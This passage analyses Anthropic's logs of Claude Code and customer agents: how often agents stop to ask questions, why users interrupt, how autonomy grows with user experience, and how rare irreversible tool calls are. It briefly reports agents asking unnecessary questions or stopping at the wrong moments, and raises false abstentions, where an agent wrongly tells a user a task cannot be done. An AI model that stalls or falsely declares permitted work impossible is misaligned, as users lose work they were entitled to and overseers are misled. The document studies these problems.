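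Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but this increase was slower. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because complex tasks usually have more steps and so more chances to ask. An agent that asked a question at random after 1% of its steps, with no idea which tasks were hard, would ask at least one question in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 26% of thirty-step tasks. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing questions per step, or checking whether Claude asks more on the tasks it would otherwise get wrong.

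Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
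| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About one stop in eight is a request for credentials or access, which is the clearest case of an agent reporting a blocker. When Claude asks for test results, it is relying on the user to run a check that it presumably cannot run itself. The largest group, stops to offer a choice between approaches, may partly reflect the product's design, since a planning mode encourages an agent to present options.

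In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied something the agent lacked or corrected something it had got wrong. Claude must have been able to avoid some of these by asking. In others, it may not have been able to tell that anything was missing, so a lower threshold for asking would not have helped.

Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. But experienced users also let Claude act without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions among those with 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% among newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which alone would lead to more interruptions.

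Among customers' own agents, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers these upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, but a rule to pause before such steps would interrupt very little of an agent's work.

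Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic staff doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions across all tasks fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, better tools or more experienced users could explain both changes, so the figures don't show that intervening less improved results.

### What one company's logs leave out

The logs cover one company's models, and the Claude Code sessions are overwhelmingly software engineering. A lawyer might want an agent to ask more questions beforehand than a programmer would, because a programmer can often check the agent's work by running it, while a lawyer may have to redo the research to find a mistake. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying sessions to check it. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000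 people, running to April 2026, but these come from the same product, so they cannot show how other companies' agents behave.

Nobody recorded which tasks were feasible, which is a more serious gap for the choice between starting and investigating. When Claude works for 40 minutes without asking a question, the log looks much the same whether it was right to continue or had missed a blocker in the first minute. If Claude does ask, the log doesn't show whether it would have guessed correctly and saved the user the trouble of answering.

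False abstentions are especially easy to miss. If Claude wrongly tells a user that something can't be done and the user believes it, the session ends early and without an interruption. In the logs, it could look like a session in which Claude gave good advice.
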